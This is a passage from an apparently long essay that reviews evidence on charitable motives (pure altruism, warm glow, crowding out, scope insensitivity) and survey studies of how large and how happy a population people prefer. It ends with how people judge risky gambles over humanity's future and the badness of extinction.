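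Pure altruism wrongly predicts that the share of people who give falls towards zero as the economy grows (Andreoni, 1988, *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*). The pure altruist with $1,000, for example, stops giving once others have given more than about $111. Andreoni later named National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as organisations that a model of pure altruism is unlikely to describe.

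### Warm glow in a crowd

Most donors have both motives to some extent, and how much each matters for their next dollar depends on how many other people give. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002) worked out how in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*. In the formula above, another dollar is worth α/G to a donor because of the good it does and β/g because of the glow. With N identical donors, G is N times g, so the altruistic part is α/(βN) times as large as the glow. If α is 0.09 and β is 0.01, altruism counts nine times as much as warm glow for a lone donor. With 100 donors, it counts for only 9% as much, because the others have already paid for most of what she wanted, even though she cares about the cause as much as before.

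There is also an opposing effect, because each altruistic donor offsets part of what the government gives to a cause, so more donors could offset more of it. Ribar and Wilhelm proved that the first effect outweighs this one for a wide class of utility functions, provided that the glow from a first dollar never vanishes. With the weights above, a tax-funded grant crowds out 70% of its value in private gifts if there is one donor, 37% with 10 donors, 15% with 50 and 9% with 100.

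They then looked at 125 American charities working on relief and development abroad between 1986 and 1992. They chose this field because American donors are unlikely to benefit from it themselves. They compared each charity's donations with its government funding from year to year, adjusting for changes in its leadership and for events that affected everyone in the same region or line of work. In the version of the analysis that found the largest drop, an extra government dollar went with 13 cents less in private donations, and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than 23 cents. An extra dollar spent by similar charities went with a drop of about 5 cents. An extra dollar spent on fundraising went with more than $8 in donations over two years. Donors apparently responded much more to being asked than to what others had already funded.

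A disaster could raise both government funding and donations, which would hide some crowding out. Ribar and Wilhelm tried to adjust for this, but found no good way to isolate changes in government funding that were unrelated to donors. Donors may also not know how much governments give, although Ribar and Wilhelm calculated that donors would have to be extremely uncertain for this to make full crowding out look like no crowding out.

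A more important problem is that little crowding out doesn't show whether concern for others is satiable, because warm glow and unlimited concern for the total both predict it. If a donor's concern is linear, she values every extra famine victim fed as much as the last. A government grant then doesn't reduce the value of her next dollar, so she gives as much as before. We therefore can't use the data on the 125 charities to distinguish the two motives. They lead to different behavior when the donor herself gets richer. A linear altruist gives away every extra dollar she earns, as we will see below, and hardly anyone does that.

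### Books for a child whose house has burned down

Nobody can control how much others give to a real charity. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, solved this by creating a tiny charity for each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a child aged 1 to 12 whose home had just had a serious fire. A foundation put a fixed sum towards books for the child, the student could add to it, and the Red Cross delivered the books. The students knew that nobody else would give that child books.

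Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the researchers carried out one of them at random. Two pairs of decisions tested crowding out by moving $6 from the student to the foundation:

| Foundation gives | Student has | Fall in gift per dollar moved | Corrected for students who gave nothing or everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, then $10 | $46, then $40 | 94 cents | 97 cents |
| $28, then $34 | $46, then $40 | 77 cents | 82 cents |

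When the child was due to receive few books, the students behaved almost exactly like pure altruists. When the child already had a good number, they offset less of the foundation's money, as the model with both motives predicts. The evidence for this drop in crowding out is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Earlier experiments measured crowding out at only one level of giving, and most reported less than 100%. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that a single figure isn't enough to identify the motive. Even a donor who feels only warm glow, with a β of 0.8, cuts her gift by 80 cents when she is taxed a dollar, because she is a dollar poorer. One earlier experiment found either no crowding out or complete crowding out, depending on how the experimenters described the tax.

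The best-fitting weights were 0.594 for altruism and 0.021 for warm glow. With these weights in the formula, a student with $40 gives about $23 when the foundation gives $4, $15 when it gives $28, and $4 when it gives $100. Her gift never falls below about $2. Without the warm glow, she would stop giving once the foundation gave about $59. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues calculate that when the foundation gives more than roughly $62, warm glow is the only motive still affecting the decision. So in a large charity, a donor would seem to give only for the warm glow even if she cared 28 times as much about the child's books.

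This is good evidence that the students cared less about each additional book for the same child, which is unsurprising, since a child has less use for a twentieth book than for a first. It doesn't show whether the students would care ten times as much about ten children.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Environmental economists have tested this more directly with contingent valuation surveys, which ask people how much they would pay to protect something, such as a wetland they will never visit. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based on such surveys and hired researchers to investigate the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992).

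Researchers interviewed shoppers in two malls about a plan to keep migrating waterfowl out of ponds of waste oil. Some heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000, which is roughly the range of deaths from real spills. On average, they said they would pay about $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

The shoppers valued 200,000 birds only 10% more than 2,000, but I doubt this means their concern was almost completely satiated by the first 2,000. Each shopper heard one number and had no way to judge whether it was large. The questionnaire also described all three numbers as small parts of the bird population, the largest about 2%. Somebody who heard "less than 1%" may have priced the plan as a minor improvement without thinking about the number of birds.

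Insensitivity of this kind to the size of a benefit is called scope insensitivity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had found something similar in a telephone survey around Vancouver. One group put a value on a long list of environmental services, then said how much of it should go to preparing for natural disasters, and then how much of that should go to rescue equipment and staff. A second group started with disasters, and a third heard only about the rescue equipment and staff. Bishop gives the averages:

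| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Preparing for disasters | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered to pay about the same amount for whichever they heard about first, the whole list of services or a small part of it. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction rather than valuing the services, and that a contribution to one good cause provides about as much of it as a contribution to another.

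Bishop objects that this explanation is not Andreoni's warm glow, although its proponents cite Andreoni. Andreoni's donors pay real money for their satisfaction and weigh it against other things they could buy, whereas the people in the survey paid nothing. He also argues that warm glow would produce such results only in extreme cases, since anyone who cares about the cause at all should pay more for more of it. He finds little evidence that free moral satisfaction causes the results either, because similar inconsistencies appear when people value ordinary private goods, and even when they spend real money. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit the warm-glow explanation. They suggest instead that people focus on the kind of good and neglect its quantity.

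If they are right, scope insensitivity is mostly a fact about attention, and we should not infer satiable preferences from it.

### One child or many

Psychologists have even reported that people give less when more people need help, a pattern called compassion fade. A 2019 meta-analysis led by Marcus Butts found that, on average, both willingness to help and actual help fall as the number in need rises. It links the fall to people's beliefs that helping will feel less good and make less difference.

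A satiable preference can't explain people giving less to help eight children than to help one. Someone whose concern is fully satisfied by helping one child would pay just as much to help eight. The studies also often vary how many people are in need, not how many a gift would help. If $5 buys the same number of meals in a famine of a thousand people as in a famine of a million, a person who values every meal equally should give the same in both. If she gives less in the larger famine, that is a mistake or a matter of feeling, and is little evidence of how she values helping more people.

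The identifiable-victim effect, the best-known relative of compassion fade, has not held up well. In a 2007 study by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Other psychologists repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people and found practically no effect. When a charity wrote to nearly 26,000 past donors, letters describing one person did not bring in significantly larger gifts than letters describing a general need. In a 2016 meta-analysis, the average effect was already tiny, a correlation of about 0.05.

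In most of these studies, people don't care much more about millions of victims than about one, but it is unsafe to say that they care less about the millions.

### Better surveys and side-by-side choices

The economist Richard Carson, a leading defender of contingent valuation, replied to the bird study by reviewing more than thirty tests in which separate groups valued smaller and larger amounts of the same thing. In the large majority, the group asked about the larger amount would pay significantly more. He blamed the failures on poor surveys, such as short mall interviews about vaguely described plans that respondents had no reason to think anyone would carry out. Bishop reports that a panel of prominent economists who advised the American government in 1993 considered insensitivity to scope perhaps the strongest argument against the method, but thought that careful surveys that tested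 for it could give useful estimates.

Carson's reply is a good answer to the claim that people ignore quantity. But a survey passes his test if people offer more for more birds, even if the increase is only just large enough for the sample to detect. If shoppers had offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000, a big enough survey would have passed, even though their concern rose extremely slowly with the number of birds. The tests rule out a completely flat curve but give little evidence that the curve is close to a straight line.

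Answers also change when people see the options together. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people who considered only one appeal offered more for a single identified child than for a group of children, but people who had to choose between the two favoured the group. Similarly, in the Vancouver survey, people who had the whole list gave rescue equipment $14 out of $136, while people who heard only about the equipment gave it $123. Those with the whole list were almost bound to give it less because the interviewers asked them to divide a total, but people also have to divide a real budget.

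Side-by-side choices are probably better evidence of what people would want on reflection, because respondents have the relevant information. But they don't show how much more the larger group matters to respondents. Choosing it requires no extra sacrifice, as with the largest prize in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, so someone whose concern is 99% satisfied by saving 2,000 birds will still choose to save 200,000.

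### What a linear altruist would give

People give things up for strangers when they donate to charity, so we can ask how much they would donate if their concern for others were linear. Let a person's utility be

ln(c) + k·a

where c is what she spends on herself, a is what she gives to others and k is the value of a dollar given. Set her income at 1. She spends on herself until the next dollar is worth no more there than it would be to others, which happens when 1/c = k. If she gives away 2%, she spends 0.98 on herself, so k is about 1.02.

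If she were a thousand times richer, another dollar given would still be worth 1.02, so she would still spend 0.98 on herself and give away the other 999.02, or 99.9% of her income. At twice her original income she would give 51%, and at ten times, 90%. Her spending on herself would stop rising at the same point for any η above zero, so the result doesn't depend on the logarithm.

Americans give about 2% of their disposable income. People who report more than $10 million a year on their tax returns give a larger share, but one closer to 10% than to 99.9%. Forbes estimates that most of the 400 richest Americans have so far given away less than 5% of their fortunes. More than 200 of the world's very rich have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth. A few people behave like the woman in the example. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops,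 gave away nearly all of about $8 billion and lived in a rented flat, and Warren Buffett has promised to give away more than 99% of his fortune.

Giving also responds too weakly to how much good a dollar does. If a sponsor matches every dollar given, k doubles, and the woman who gave 2% should now give 51%. If the sponsor adds three dollars to each of hers, she should give 75%. Dean Karlan and John List tested matching on about 50,000 past donors to an American charity. Offering a match raised donations by about a fifth, but adding two or three dollars per dollar given raised them no more than adding one.

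The test doesn't quite show that people's concern for others has strongly diminishing returns. A pure altruist would value the total good done in the world, and her returns to that total could diminish as sharply as you like. The world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on helping the poor, so even if she gave $10 million, she would change the total by only a tiny fraction. The value of her next dollar would hardly change, and she should go on giving, exactly as the linear altruist does. Giving a steady 2% at every income is therefore inconsistent with almost any serious concern for the total. It fits people who care about their own gift, or who follow a custom such as the tithe, which sets a fair share of income whatever the gift achieves.

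We can still work out how fast the value of one's own giving falls. Let ε (epsilon) be the counterpart of η for money given away, and use Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26 for the curve on her own spending. Someone who gives 2% at an ordinary income then has these values of ε, depending on what she gives with a thousand times as much:

| Share given at 1,000 times the income | ε |
|---|---|
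| 2% | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.78 |
| 99.9% | 0 |

As with η, the threshold for a ceiling is 1. The typical rich donor, with a share of about 10%, is almost exactly at that threshold. Someone who keeps the Giving Pledge is below it, though their preferences are still far from linear. These estimates are uncertain because they compare different people and assume that the rich once had the same wants as everyone else.

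Other explanations for the gap don't involve satiable concern. Some billionaires plan to give at death, so their giving so far understates what they will give. Others hold their wealth as shares in a company that they want to control. Some doubt that charities can spend another billion as well as the last, which would make k fall because of the charities, not the donor. And anyone who gave away 90% of every pay rise would never have become a billionaire, so lists of the very rich leave out the people who care most about strangers.

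This evidence makes a strong linear concern for others unlikely in most people. A man who spends $20 million a year on himself gets about 1/400 as much from his next dollar as someone living on $50,000 if η is 1, and about 1/1,900 as much if η is 1.26. If he would rather spend that dollar than give it away, even though he believes it would do a stranger some good, then any linear value he places on giving must be smaller still, compared with 1.02 on the same scale for the woman in the example. He could have a linear concern too weak to affect how he uses $20 million, although it might matter a great deal if he were dividing up galaxies.

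## How large a population do people think is best?

Donors give up their own money to help strangers, so small gifts may reflect their own wants more than their view of how many other people should live well. Surveys can remove that conflict by asking people to compare whole populations, since they give up nothing by choosing the larger one. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine such experiments with 5,776 people.

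### One more happy person

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making existing people happy but are neutral about creating new happy people, and many philosophers find this intuitive. If most other people agreed, they would see no reason to want a larger population, however happy, and we wouldn't need to ask at what size they would stop wanting more people.

Caviola and colleagues described to 157 people a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They then asked how much better or worse a world of a million neutral people would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The average answer was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person, 3.08 for an extremely unhappy person, and slightly above 4 for a neutral person.

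They then asked 369 people about adding a happy person to a world that contained either nobody or 10 billion neutral people. The addition scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. We would expect a drop if extra people have diminishing returns, but we can learn almost nothing from its size. If the value of a population grew with the logarithm of its size, the ten-billionth person would add about a ten-billionth as much as the first, and a seven-point scale could not record so extreme a ratio. The answers also fit the average view, because an extremely happy newcomer raises average happiness in a neutral world, though by only a hundred-millionth of a point when 10 billion people already live there.

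Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked about a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to have a third. He listed seven facts, such as that the child would be especially good at sports, and asked whether each should count morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said both that a very happy life would count in favour and that a miserable life would count against. Only about 15% counted the misery but not the happiness.

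In a follow-up, Spears told each person that the child's life would certainly be at a particular step on the 0-to-10 ladder that Gallup uses. People were more likely to count the child's life in favour of having the child if it would be a 9 than if it would be a 7, so they weren't just checking that the life would be bearable. However, the share who counted it in favour rose less steeply as good lives got better than the share who counted it against rose as bad lives got worse.

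Few of these respondents were neutral about creating happy people, but someone can think a third child's happiness is a reason to have her and also that 10 billion people are plenty.

### Ten times as many

To see how the preference for larger populations changes with scale, Caviola and colleagues asked people which of two civilisations they would prefer if only one could exist. One was ten times the size of the other. Both would last for millions of years, and everybody in them led a life "filled with bliss and joy". Each had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. People answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

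After dropping people who rejected the assumptions or failed the checks, they had 789 respondents. About half rated happy civilisations and the rest rated unhappy ones, and everybody then rated civilisations of people whose lives were exactly neutral. These are the average answers:

| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
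| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

People preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, slightly preferred 10 million to 1 million, and on average preferred 1 billion to 10 billion.

On the total view, the larger happy civilisation is ten times as good in every pair, so people who hold this view should prefer it equally strongly each time. On the average view, the two are equally good, so the answer should always be 4. People with a bounded preference should lean less towards the larger civilisation as both grow, but they should never prefer the smaller one, because extra happy people become worth very little but never make things worse. If the average answer is below 4, either people think that adding happy people beyond some size makes things worse, or they have a worry that the instructions failed to remove.

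People also disagreed widely. The standard deviation of the answers about billions was 1.99, which is about what we would get if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points. Many people must have clearly preferred 10 billion, and many others 1 billion. The average was only about a seventh of a standard deviation below neutral, so it would be misleading to say that people in general prefer the smaller civilisation.

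When Caviola and colleagues asked people to name the ideal size for a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million people, less than one five-thousandth of the number alive today.

### Why would anyone want fewer happy people?

The most obvious reason people may prefer a limited population is that they imagine crowding. Several respondents wrote that an overly large civilisation would be overcrowded, although the instructions said that it wouldn't be. Caviola and colleagues excluded people who admitted assuming this, but the remaining respondents could have accepted the instructions and still pictured a crowded city.

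The answers about neutral lives allow a rough test of whether something other than happiness affects preferences about population size. Extra neutral people add nothing on either the total or the average view, so any preference for or against them must come from something else, such as a dislike of crowds or a liking for societies of manageable size. As the civilisations grew from thousands to billions, the rating fell by 1.17 points for neutral people and by 1.41 for happy people, so the drop for neutral people was more than four-fifths as large. People who favoured larger neutral civilisations also tended to favour larger happy ones, with a correlation of 0.70.

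Subtracting the neutral ratings from the happy ones leaves 0.47 points at the thousands, 0.35 at the millions and 0.23 at the billions. The happiness of the extra people therefore moved ratings towards the larger civilisation at every size, but about half as much at the billions as at the thousands. This looks more like diminishing returns than a best size of 1.5 million. The correction is crude, because points on a rating scale can't safely be subtracted and the neutral averages include ratings from people who had just rated unhappy civilisations.

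Respondents may also not have thought they were choosing the size of humanity, since the instructions left open whether other human populations existed elsewhere. Someone who prefers a town to a megacity doesn't necessarily want fewer people in the world, and someone who names 1.5 million as the ideal civilisation might welcome a thousand of them. A small civilisation can also contain many people over time. If lives last 80 years, a civilisation of 1.5 million that survives for 5 million years will contain more than 90 billion people, which is not far short of the number who have ever been born.

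The numbers people had just read probably had a large influence on the figure of 1.5 million. People gave their ideal population after comparing civilisations that ranged from 1,000 to 10 billion people, and the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 3 million. People without a firm opinion would naturally choose something in the middle, as some may have done with the eight prizes in Bain and Bongiorno's lottery.

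An earlier survey that started from a larger number got very different answers. Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people?*, asked people to rank populations of either "10 billion" or "many more" in which everyone led a bad, good or excellent life. Caviola and colleagues report that 46% thought "many more" excellent lives were better than 10 billion, and 35% said the same for good lives. Only 12% were indifferent to size when the quality of life was the same. In Caviola's survey, by contrast, half of respondents wanted no more than 1.5 million happy lives. The wording differed in other ways, and some of Spears's respondents also mentioned overpopulation, but the gap is too wide for either number to be a reliable measure of how many people anyone wants.

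### Fewer unhappy people

When the civilisations were unhappy, people preferred the smaller one at every scale, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Their ratings fell from 3.04 for populations in the thousands to 2.32 for populations in the billions. In Spears's ranking, 69% preferred 10 billion bad lives to many more bad lives, a much larger share than chose either option when the lives were good.

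Caviola and colleagues call this asymmetric scope sensitivity. People seem to lose interest in extra happy lives as a population grows, but stay concerned about extra unhappy ones. The researchers suggest that people may consider suffering worse than equally intense happiness is good, or may have imagined the suffering as more intense than the happiness.

The neutral ratings show a general liking for smaller civilisations, which lowers ratings as populations grow, whether people are happy or unhappy. This makes interest in happy people appear to fade and aversion to unhappy people appear to grow. Measured from the neutral ratings, the effect of unhappiness also shrinks, though less than the effect of happiness does, from 1.61 points at the thousands to 1.42 at the millions and 1.16 at the billions. Many people may also have been so close to the bottom of the scale already that they had little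 room to rate unhappy populations any lower. Unhappiness still moved the answers between three and five times as far as happiness did, and Caviola and colleagues found that the overall difference remained after they adjusted for each person's views on neutral civilisations.

In other experiments, they measured the same imbalance within a single world. They asked 474 people to imagine a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some always feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest always feeling as if they were being tortured. On average, people said about 75% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed, or three happy people for every unhappy one. People gave the same figure for the share of time that a single person should spend happy.

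Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so 278 other people considered mild good and bad feelings of exactly equal strength. The average answer fell to about 61%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of people gave the good and bad feelings equal weight by answering 50% or 51%.

People's answers hardly followed the arithmetic of the scale. In another experiment with 356 people, Caviola and colleagues varied how intense the feelings were, with mild feelings at 1 point from neutral and extreme ones at 100. Here are the average answers beside the share that would make the points add up to zero:

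| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share that must be happy | Share that balances the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |

In a population of mildly happy people and people in the worst agony imaginable, at least 99% should have to be happy for the happiness to outweigh the suffering, and more if suffering gets extra weight. People asked for 82%. In the opposite case, where a few people in bliss could outweigh many slightly unhappy ones, they still asked for 62%. People seem to have wanted a comfortable majority to be happy and adjusted that share slightly for intensity.

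Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, an expert review commissioned by The Unjournal, notes that some of the results seem contradictory. People wanted three happy lives to make up for each unhappy one, yet they judged that adding a happy person is as good as adding an unhappy person is bad. He suggests, in a passage Reinstein quotes in a summary of the evaluations, that the wording of the question might create the imbalance. Caviola and colleagues asked what it would take for a world to be positive overall. Someone who treats happiness and suffering the same may want 75% of people to be happy before calling a world good, want 75% to be unhappy before calling it bad, and consider everything in between too close to call. Nobody has yet asked people both what would make a world positive overall and what would make it negative.

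If the imbalance is real, though, it could affect how large a population people should want. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, an essay on surveys of people's values, distinguishes how much good a person thinks is needed to make up for a unit of bad from how much bad they expect for each unit of good. Suppose someone thinks it takes three happy people to make up for each unhappy one, and otherwise holds the total view. If 90% of a civilisation is happy, each 100 people are worth 90 − 3 × 10 = 60 points, and a civilisation ten times the size is ten times as good. If 70% are happy, each 100 people are worth 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 points, and the larger civilisation is ten times as bad.

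A large population is much less attractive to someone whose desire for happy people is satiable but whose aversion to unhappy people has no limit. Suppose that the value of happy people follows the ceiling curve from the first section, reaching half its maximum at 1.5 million people, and that each unhappy person subtracts three times what the first happy person adds. Even if only 1% of people are unhappy, the best civilisation has about 7 million people, and one with more than about 50 million is worse than none at all.

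Such a person might not believe that everyone in a civilisation of 10 billion could be happy. A commenter on *The long term future: an attitude survey* makes a similar point about people who hold the total view. They can coherently prefer the smaller of two worlds if they think things will go terribly wrong for more people in the larger one. Caviola and colleagues stipulated in their experiment that everybody was happy, but respondents who ignored what they had read about crowding may have ignored this too.

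The oddest result is that the median ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100 people, although anyone who wanted only to minimise suffering would have said zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may care about humanity continuing to exist, apart from how anyone's life goes. If so, a small population would fully satisfy that wish, because humanity continues to exist whether it has 100 people or 10 billion.

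### More people or happier people?

Real choices about population usually affect how well people live as well as how many there are. Caviola and colleagues offered 825 people a choice between 4,000 people at +60 on the happiness scale and 6,000 people at +40. Both populations total 240,000 points, so anyone who cares only about the total should be indifferent. On average, participants preferred the smaller, happier population, with a mean of 2.35 on the seven-point scale, where 1 was a strong preference for that population. The mean was 2.23 with 4 million and 6 million people, and 2.25 with 4 billion and 6 billion.

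Averaged over the three pairs, the preference for happier people was 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for ten times as many happy people. The preference for happier people was nearly the same at every population size, which suggests that people compared 60 with 40 and paid little attention to the number of inhabitants.

Only 47% of participants said the totals were equal when asked directly, and about a third or fewer could calculate the total. More than a third gave 60 and 40 as the totals, apparently without multiplying by the number of people. The result still has some value as a measure of how people weigh totals against averages, because the pattern was the same among those who got everything right.

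Respondents who got it right may have had a reason unrelated to averages to prefer the happier population. The totals are equal only if a life at +60 is one and a half times as good as a life at +40. Respondents who thought it was twice as good would prefer the 4,000 lives at +60 even on the total view, because those lives would count as much as 8,000 lives at +40.

In three earlier surveys, Spears (2017) asked people to choose between smaller, richer populations and larger, poorer ones. People gave weight to both income and size, and on average were more likely to choose an option when he made its population larger. Women were less likely than men to choose the larger population with the lower average. Incomes are easier to picture than points of happiness, but Spears's respondents may have disagreed about how happy a given income makes people. (Two further experiments by Caviola and colleagues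 test whether careful thought changes how people weigh numbers against averages, and a later section covers them.)

The two teams agree that most people care about both population size and quality of life, and that few hold the pure total view or the pure average view. Neither team worked out a rate at which people trade size against quality that would hold at a larger scale.

### What the answers measure

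All of these respondents were Americans recruited online, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments. Caviola and colleagues paid 45 cents for the questions about happy and unhappy civilisations. People in a country with a fast-growing population, or one where most villages are emptying, might prefer a quite different population size. The anonymous second reviewer for The Unjournal suggested that the experiment about adding one person be repeated around the world, to see whether the answers depend on how good life is in each country.

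Reinstein searched for studies that followed up this work and found none. He calls for repeat surveys with samples from around the world and differently worded questions. In a newer experiment on a related question, *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) asked 543 people online which general principles about populations they accepted, then gave them particular cases that could conflict with those principles. They were studying how people resolve such conflicts, not how large a population people want.

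The second reviewer also objected that people have no experience of choosing between populations and that their answers had no consequences, so participants may have said what seemed socially acceptable. People who rejected the idea of a happiness scale could not take part in most of the experiments, even if they had good reasons. According to The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), the data show how ordinary people "resist purely arithmetic approaches".

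The second reviewer points out that whatever makes people answer unnaturally should affect every version of a question, so we can trust differences between versions more than the level of any one answer. The fall in ratings from thousands to billions is therefore better evidence than the last rating being below 4, and both are much better evidence than the figure of 1.5 million.

People's inability to picture such numbers is harder to set aside because it most affects the answers about billions. A respondent can imagine towns of 1,000 and 10,000 people and knows which she would prefer. She probably can't picture the difference between a billion people and 10 billion, just as the shoppers in the bird survey couldn't judge how many 200,000 birds were. This scope insensitivity would bring the ratings for happy people closer to neutral even if she valued every happy life equally. It wouldn't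 make her prefer the smaller civilisation, so the final rating of 3.71 still needs another explanation, most likely crowding.

People might also answer differently if they had to create the population rather than just judge it. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues asked some people what share of a world's inhabitants would have to be happy before they would press a button to create it. This group required a larger share than people who only had to say whether it was better for the world to exist.

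## Would people risk a good future for a much larger one?

Caviola and colleagues asked people which civilisation they preferred, but choosing the larger one carried no risk. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's test, it does. Humanity can either have common-sense utopia for certain or take a 50-50 gamble. If the gamble succeeds, equally happy people fill all 20 billion reachable galaxies. If it fails, everyone dies.

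### What each kind of preference predicts

Someone should take the gamble if the chance of success is greater than the value of common-sense utopia divided by the value of the larger future. The figures from the first section give these thresholds:

| What the person values | Smallest chance worth taking |
|---|---|
| Happy people, in proportion to their number | 1 in 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Each doubling of the population equally | about 30% |
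| Scale up to a low ceiling, with common-sense utopia 80% of the way there | 80% |
| Average happiness only | certainty |
| Humanity's survival only | certainty |

Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, gives the general argument behind the first row. If the value of lives simply adds up, a small chance of improving the far future is worth more than a certain improvement to lives today, as long as enough people will live in that future.

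The answers differ even at ordinary odds. With a 50% chance of success, people in the first two rows should accept the gamble and the rest should refuse, so a survey offering those odds could reveal a lot about people's preferences.

### The closest anyone has come to asking

No published survey appears to include this choice, so all the evidence is indirect. Visitors to the website *Should we build ASI* can vote on a similar gamble. Building an artificial superintelligence would have a 90% chance of curing all diseases, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of killing everyone.

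Visitors to a website choose whether to vote, so the tally would be weak evidence of what most people think. It would also be weak evidence of how much people value scale, because the vote is about whether to risk today's world for better lives, not for more lives. Someone who wants only a long and comfortable life might vote yes, while someone who wants trillions of descendants might vote no to avoid a 10% chance of losing them all.

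In *My hobby*, an informal series of online polls of Americans, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% a bad one, but the question gave no odds. In another poll, 37% favoured colonising space, 16% opposed it and the rest were unsure.

A researcher working on a planned book by MacAskill asked 403 college-educated Americans about the long-term future in more detail. Participants first read two persuasive passages. One argued that future generations matter as much as we do. The other argued that we should create as many wonderful lives as we can without making existing people worse off, and eventually settle other solar systems. Average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.50 with the first and 4.28 with the second.

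They then chose between two equally happy civilisations that would each last a million years, one with 1 billion people per generation and the other with 10 billion. The average answer was 3.56, which slightly favoured the smaller civilisation and was close to the 3.71 that Caviola and colleagues found. About three in ten (125 people) were indifferent. Of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 25 mentioned resources and 22 mentioned crowding, although the question ruled out both problems. Of the 34 who strongly preferred the larger one, 23 said it would contain more happy people.

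Many of the same respondents hoped that humanity would spread to other solar systems (the average response was 4.71). When 75 strong supporters explained why, 35 wrote about discovery or how amazing it would be, 28 thought we would need to do it to survive, and one said that more people would get to exist. Settling a few dozen stars would probably satisfy most of the reasons besides the last, so support for spreading to other solar systems is poor evidence that people want to fill space.

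The sample was small and well educated, and the passages argued for one side, which should have pushed people towards the larger civilisation. That makes their lukewarm answer more informative, though again nobody had to risk anything.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) did ask about risk, but with much smaller numbers. They gave 246 Americans a choice between saving one person today for certain and a chance, ranging from 0 to 100%, of saving ten people in a future generation. Anyone who values present and future lives equally and wants to save the most lives on average should choose the future group when that chance is above 10%.

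Law and colleagues' estimates imply that the typical participant needed roughly an 80% chance of saving ten people living 100 years from now to choose them over one person today. When the ten would live 1,000 years or more from now, the typical participant would have saved the one person today even if saving the ten was certain. The estimates for the longest periods are shaky because the statistical model was hard to fit there. Risk can't explain a refusal to save ten people for certain, so many participants must have given less weight to people in the distant future. The same bias would affect the galactic gamble, since settling other galaxies would take millions of years.

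### How bad would extinction be?

Whether people would take the gamble also depends on how bad they think its worst outcome is. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, measured this with a thought experiment of Parfit's. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

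People who care mainly about the deaths should choose the first gap, because it covers four times as many deaths. People who care mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover if a fifth of us survive. Schubert and colleagues say that those who choose the second gap find extinction "uniquely bad".

Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras. In another, they made people sterile. A third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and said that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. A fourth described that future as very long and "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

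| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the British and American public, answers to the other versions clearly differed from answers to the basic question, except that the sterility version made no statistically significant difference among Americans. The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the three outcomes differently, including 17% of the British group who answered the basic question. The last column covers only 65 people, whom Schubert and colleagues recruited through effective altruism newsletters and groups devoted to reducing extinction risk.

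In a separate American study, 78% of 183 people called human extinction bad. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). On average, people expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, which helps explain why a description of utopia changed so many answers.

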